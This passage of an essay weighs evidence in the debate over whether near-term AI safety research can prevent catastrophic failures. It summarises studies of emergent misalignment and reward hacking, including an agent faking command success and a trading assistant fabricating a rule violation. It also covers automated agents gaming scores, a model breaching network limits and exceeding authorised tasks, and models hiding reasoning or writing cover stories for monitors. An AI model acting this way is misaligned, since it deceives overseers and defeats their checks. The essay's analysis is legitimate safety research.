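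| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% in the same template |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |

The cues were benign, but they triggered behaviour as broad as in the original study. Inoculation had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" became misaligned again when told to be direct and honest.

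These experiments mostly trained models to imitate another model's answers, whereas in Anthropic's training a model reasons in writing before it answers and learns from its own attempts. Both differences seem to reduce misalignment. Under the original training instruction, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate was 11.6% when it learned from its own answers and 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Adding written reasoning cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, but the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only its format. They did not test full reinforcement learning.

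In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested a remedy that at first looked successful but then made matters worse. They trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model's output then supported this view, even when challenged. Next, they trained it on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating.

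The model became more misaligned than versions that had never seen the documents. Four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combination of ten measures, and five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores together, so chance would produce this split less than 1% of the time. Giving the model the same permission in its instructions during training did prevent the wider misalignment.

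A developer who had only questioned the model would have thought the documents had worked. This is much like the failure Yudkowsky predicts, except that further training, rather than greater intelligence, broke the patch.

The experiment also illustrates Christiano's reply, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that researchers can study such failures before they are lethal. Jose and Stastny were free to run the later training, watch their remedy fail and learn that it was shallow. No experiment on present models can rule out that a remedy will first fail in a system able to kill everyone, but researchers who have seen many remedies fail should be better at recognising a shallow one.

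### Induced failures and natural ones

A biologist can check whether a finding in mice holds in people, but Golechha and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't make a similar check, because the dangerous system does not exist yet and nobody knows what it will look like. A model organism may misbehave for reasons that would never arise in ordinary training, and a remedy that works on it may then do nothing for the real problem. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2023 and proposed to induce each failure in many different ways and look for explanations that held across all of them.

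The objection applies to reward hacking in particular. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that earlier demonstrations typically relied on artificial interventions, such as openly prompting a model to cheat. Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result suggest that such interventions strongly affect the outcome.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in March 2026 on two families of open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misalignment was patchy. One of the worst models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests, almost entirely because of a test in which a trading assistant learns that it will get a bigger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and can fabricate an offence. The model did so 65% of the time, and averaged 2.4% on the other five tests.

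The invented documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before any training on the coding tasks, an effect Anthropic had not found.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of coding tasks and let them find ways to cheat without documents or hints. GPT-OSS-120B, which often wrote "let's cheat" before it began, learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned AI while still rewarding it for cheating, but that didn't work either.

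| Experiment | Models | How they learned the tricks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude | Instructions or invented documents | Strong on all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Instructions, invented documents or both | Patchy, mostly on two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Instructions, plus documents in some runs | Clear, unless the instructions permitted cheating |
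| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | By discovering them in training | Essentially none |

In every experiment that produced wider misalignment, the researchers had given the models descriptions of the tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait and perhaps to associate it with a malicious character. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models became misaligned when only their instructions described the tricks.

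The choice of model may matter too, since GPT-OSS-120B barely became misaligned in the British experiment when it had only instructions. But both it and Kimi became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples, as Betley had done with GPT-4o. Yudelson and Ivanov's reinforcement learning may also have been too weak, or their tasks so varied that the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general character.

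In Anthropic's August 2026 study, a model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user plan an attack, which also suggests that cheating often doesn't spread to other behavior. The November 2025 result is therefore good evidence that cheating can spread into worse behavior, but not that it usually does. Evidence on the remedies is also mixed. Inoculation worked for Jose and Stastny but showed no clear benefit in the British experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a reader, however, that their low rates and wide margins of error made this result hard to interpret.

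At least one other developer has taken the result seriously. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites it when discussing reward hacking, and reports 305 fixes to the tasks used to train a new model. Some of the tasks had leaked their own answers. A developer would want to fix such tasks anyway, because a model that can look up the answer learns little about programming, but the fixes also remove opportunities to cheat.

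### Could anyone have said it beforehand?

Yudkowsky complained in the 2021 chat that almost all safety research taught him nothing he could not have said before the paper appeared. He said this years before these experiments, but it is fair to judge them by the same standard.

One participant in an online discussion of emergent misalignment thought it failed the test. This person had always expected current training methods to generalise in "a ton of crazy ways", and would have predicted something like it five years earlier. They thought the lesson was that people have very little ability to predict or control what a model learns, and that researchers who concentrate on fixing this one example have missed that lesson.

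The general prediction was correct, and *AGI Ruin* contains a similar one in item 17, where Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a general method for putting particular inner properties into a system. But the prediction is so broad that almost any strange result would have confirmed it. It gives no reason to expect that insecure code would lead to praise for Nazis, that a teaching purpose would mostly prevent this, or that permission to cheat would remove most of the harm from cheating. The participant did not name anyone who had predicted these details.

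Another participant argued that the result went against what many people had expected. In item 33, Yudkowsky describes AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but these models behaved like cartoon villains, apparently modelled on characters in human writing. Training on a few good examples also restored their good behaviour surprisingly well. Item 33 could still be true, because it is about how an AI thinks, and an alien mind could produce a villain's lines. But the result gives researchers specific questions to investigate, namely which characters a model has learned from its training data and what makes it adopt one.

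The researchers' own record is better evidence that these results were hard to predict, because they had thought hard about the experiments and still got results wrong. Betley and colleagues concluded that the teaching examples were harmless, but a follow-up that Betley co-wrote found that they were not entirely harmless. Jose and Stastny saw a straightforward case for expecting their documents to protect the model. Golechha and colleagues were surprised by the effect of a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. With the penalty, models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

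Yudkowsky seems to have learned something from emergent misalignment, since he was among those who saw some hope in it. He could still say that such lessons are too small to matter for a superintelligence. Emergent misalignment also supports his doubt, in item 13, that researchers can foresee the dangerous problems, because apparently nobody foresaw it in any detail. But Betley and colleagues found it in a model too weak to hurt them, so researchers can discover at least some problems early without predicting them.

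## What evidence could decide the dispute

The critics and their opponents have watched the same models for years and still disagree, partly because nobody can run the decisive experiment. In MIRI's current version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed if they could go back in time whenever an AI destroyed everything. Since they can't, they have to infer how a lethal system would behave from systems that aren't lethal.

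The two sides also often expect the same thing from those weaker systems. Soares doesn't predict much more advance evidence of any kind, so both sides may have expected the good behavior seen in a present model.

### How much a result should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let C be the critics' claim that remedies found on weak systems fail on much stronger ones, and let E be some result. Then

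P(C given E) = P(C) × P(E if C is true) / [P(C) × P(E if C is true) + P(not C) × P(E if C is false)].

A result helps decide the dispute only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the critics are right. If they see a model behave well, which is 90% likely on either view, Bayes' rule gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), which is still 50%. If they instead see a remedy still work after a large jump in capability, which is 30% likely if the critics are right and 70% likely if they are wrong, the chance falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), or 30%.

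| Result | Chance if the critics are right | Chance if they are wrong | Probability that they are right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present model behaves well | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A remedy survives a large jump in capability | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| The remedy fails after the jump | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The rule also means that critics can't count only the bad results. If good behaviour is 90% likely on both views, bad behaviour is 10% likely on both, so neither is evidence for either view. To cite a misbehaving model as evidence, a critic has to hold that misbehaviour is likelier on the critics' view, say 20% against 10%. A bad result then raises the probability of the critics' view from 50% to 67%. But good behaviour is now 80% likely on the critics' view and 90% likely on the other, so a good result lowers that probability from 50% to 47%.

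OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and says readers should weigh that absence alongside signs that the model recognises tests.

Even an informative result won't settle the matter for someone who starts out nearly certain. A person who is 95% confident and then sees the remedy still work after the jump should lower that confidence only to 89%.

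### Whether remedies carry over to stronger models

The most useful test is to find a remedy on a weak model and check whether it still works on a much stronger one. The result would bear on the premises that the lethal problem barely appears in weak systems and that near-term research doesn't address it.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a modest version of this test. The researchers set AI agents to work on ten known failures of small open models, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected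 any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect closes half the gap. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking.

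Chen and colleagues then applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and tested them on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The improvement held for all ten failures.

This is good evidence that a training method can work again on a somewhat larger model. Christiano's position depends on results like that, because he expects developers to keep retraining their systems as capability rises. But the sharp left turn is about whether a system keeps the good behaviour it already has, and the researchers trained each larger model afresh. They didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The models in this comparison were also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, so a critic could have been almost as confident as anyone else that the methods would carry over.

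In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Anthropic reports that the best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index, and the alignment scores came from automated conversations.

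*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, addressed the wider gap that worries the critics, between people and an AI that surpasses them. As a stand-in for that gap, it used a strong model supervised only by a weaker one. AI agents looked for ways to train the strong model, and after 800 hours of combined work they found a method that recovered 97% of the lost performance on a set of chat data, by Anthropic's measure. A score of 100% would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The experimenters could calculate the score because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people can't check.

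Researchers could test Soares's prediction more closely by training a property into a model, training only its capabilities for a long time, and then checking whether it still has the property in unfamiliar situations. Jose and Stastny did something like this on a small scale, and the belief they had trained into their model did not protect it once later training rewarded cheating. That result favours the critics, although the later training wasn't making the model much more intelligent.

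### Tracing the work of 2016 to 2019

Another test is whether developers' current methods and assessments draw on early near-term research. This would help test the critics' premise that such research doesn't touch the lethal problem, but the result could support the critics more strongly than it could count against them. If no developers use the research, it probably hasn't helped with dangerous systems, but even if they all use it, it may have helped only with products.

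Of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, scalable oversight has most clearly led to later work, above all RLHF. Chen and colleagues note that training the backflipping robot of 2017 took 900 human comparisons, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat later took more than 1.4 million. Their own agents relied heavily on preference optimisation, a newer, related method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, usually without a separate reward model. On power seeking, 95% of the proposals used it.

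Reward hacking is still a research target under that name, as one of the ten failures in the August 2026 study, but the study's tests for it come from papers published in 2023 and 2024. Only two of the datasets behind the study's safety benchmarks date from 2016 to 2019. One is a collection of science questions and the other supplied occupations for a test of social bias, so neither came from work on the five problems.

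Distributional shift remains mainly as a habit of testing models under conditions that differ from training. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from their agents, and OpenAI says which of its alignment tests it built after training. This is sound practice, but machine learning researchers were holding back test data long before 2016.

The problems of side effects and safe exploration have mostly reappeared as accidents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a model that sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also reports that another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, after which OpenAI stopped the training run and paused similar work. The earlier examples of a robot breaking a vase or putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet were reasonable warnings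 of such events. But stopping a run and investigating it doesn't require any algorithm from that earlier research.

The 2016 agenda therefore did well at naming problems that would matter, and it led to one method of lasting importance. Its record on tests and other remedies looks much weaker. It is hard to give the agenda full credit even for its successful predictions, because companies would have run into reward hacking as soon as they trained capable agents, whether or not anyone had named it.

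A fair comparison would trace the influence of MIRI's papers from the same years as well as that of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". OpenAI now requires a model to stay within what its user has authorised, and this requirement is at least as close to MIRI's work on agents that accept correction as it is to the example of the robot and the vase in "Concrete Problems". If both traditions turned out to have supplied names for problems but few working methods, the comparison would give little reason to prefer either.

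### Predictions made in advance

If both sides wrote down forecasts in advance, neither could wait to see a result before explaining it. The forecasts would mainly help test the premise that the lethal problem barely appears in weak systems, because anyone who holds that premise should be able to say which failures will stay hidden and which remedies will stop working.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people with views closer to Christiano's. Christiano cited two examples that he considered relevant to how science works. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would prove wrong about the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Neither prediction is about alignment, and Christiano himself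 was wrong by a factor of a hundred about how large a model would need to be for debate to give interesting results.

In 2022, Soares suggested a more relevant exercise in an imaginary conversation with someone who hoped that careful training would be enough. Each of them would list ways to do such training. Soares would then explain why each method on the other person's list would fail, or find one that surprised him and change his mind. He put the exercise off so as not to delay his essay. It would have produced a written record that people could compare with later experiments.

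Researchers can also say before an experiment what each outcome would mean. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at Anthropic about a plan to build a deceptive version of Claude. The team would give it a hidden goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether RLHF removed that goal. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned Evan Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive, because training might destroy simple deception as inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said that if the deception disappeared, the team might just not have tried hard enough to produce it.

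That reservation was reasonable, but it meant one of the two possible results would have settled little. A 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues showed that the persistent kind of deception was possible, but not how often it arises on its own.

Numerical forecasts would be more useful. Suppose both sides choose five remedies that work on present models, and agree that each has a 30% chance of working on a much stronger model if the critics are right and a 70% chance if they are wrong. If four of the five work and the results are independent, the probability that the critics are right falls from 50% to about 7%. In practice, the results wouldn't be fully independent, because one change in how developers trained the stronger model could break several remedies at once. But both sides would have agreed beforehand that the model was strong enough to count, whereas now they argue about that after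 seeing the results.

### Whether experts can recognise progress

All these tests need people to judge the results, and Yudkowsky denied that the field can tell whether progress is real. His claim, if true, also supports the premise that the field rewards tractable work, since funders who can't tell which research matters have little to go on except visible output.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to this ability. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experimental safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a preference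 after this discussion, people who had not taken part in it agreed 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and they couldn't distinguish the other models' agreement from chance.

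Yudkowsky's supporters could cite the 53%, and his opponents the 77%. The higher figure shows that researchers share some standards, but it comes from pairs selected because somebody saw a clear difference between them. The judges could also agree and still be wrong. Wentworth would expect people who had learned the same taste for tractable problems to agree, and all ten judges came from two institutions, the MATS fellowship and a research centre called Constellation.

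The recorded discussions are more revealing than the totals because they show why researchers disagreed. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% of disagreement came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about much the same facts, and researchers can't settle those by reading proposals more carefully.

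More time might still help. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion together allowed about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Judging a finished result may be easier than judging a proposal. Christiano wrote that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field, and thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong to doubt that people could check an AI's alignment research. The study of automated researchers supports Christiano where a good measure exists, because people could see which methods scored higher without relying on taste. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, on average within 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and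 the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The lethal problems may have no such measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Yudkowsky similarly warns that many problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. Where no measure exists, automation could make mistaken confidence more likely. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", meaning arguments that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

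There are early signs of this difficulty. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, written up in dense jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed false impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and their scores often didn't reflect the purpose of the task. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

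In a better test of Yudkowsky's claim, critics and defenders would both rate completed papers without seeing who wrote them, and researchers would check several years later which papers' results held up in stronger systems. If neither group did better than chance, he would be right that the field can't tell which research is useful, but his own confidence about which research is useless would look equally doubtful.

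Automated research may also give the first real evidence on whether near-term researchers could have worked on the lethal problem instead. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. If agents take over work on easily measured failures, someone could track how many of the displaced researchers move to harder problems and what they achieve there. The results would describe researchers of the late 2020s, who may differ from those who chose near-term work in 2017.

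### The models that companies held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Digital Trends reports that it had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

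Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

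A supporter of the critics can point out that Astra's abilities improved while its alignment got worse, even though OpenAI had years of near-term research to draw on when training it. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that problems may return after a first patch. One researcher close to the work told Mills that once models are smart enough to trick people, many of the present schemes "sort of go out the window", which is much the same as what Yudkowsky has said for years.

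A defender of near-term research can reply that OpenAI's tests worked, because they exposed the faults before release and without any deaths, and the company can now investigate what went wrong. The episode also counts against the complaint that easy successes give a false sense of progress, because the test results were unwelcome and OpenAI gave up a planned launch.

Both readings are partly right, because the reports bear on two premises. They are evidence against the premise that the lethal problem barely appears in weak systems, and particularly against Soares's expectation of little further warning. They also support the premise that near-term research doesn't solve the lethal problem, since that research's remedies appear to be falling behind. Astra supports this second premise less strongly than the models Mills describes. It failed on authorisation and honest reporting, which may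 only mean that training rewarded it too strongly for finishing the job. The other models sound more dangerous, but the evidence about them comes from anonymous accounts, and there are no published results for outsiders to check.

OpenAI's next steps could be more informative than its decision to hold Astra back. The critics should lose some confidence if OpenAI finds and corrects the cause of Astra's failures, and the correction still holds in a much more capable successor on tests that played no part in training. If the successor only passes the tests that Astra failed, the critics need not change their view, because a model that had learned to recognise those tests would also pass them.
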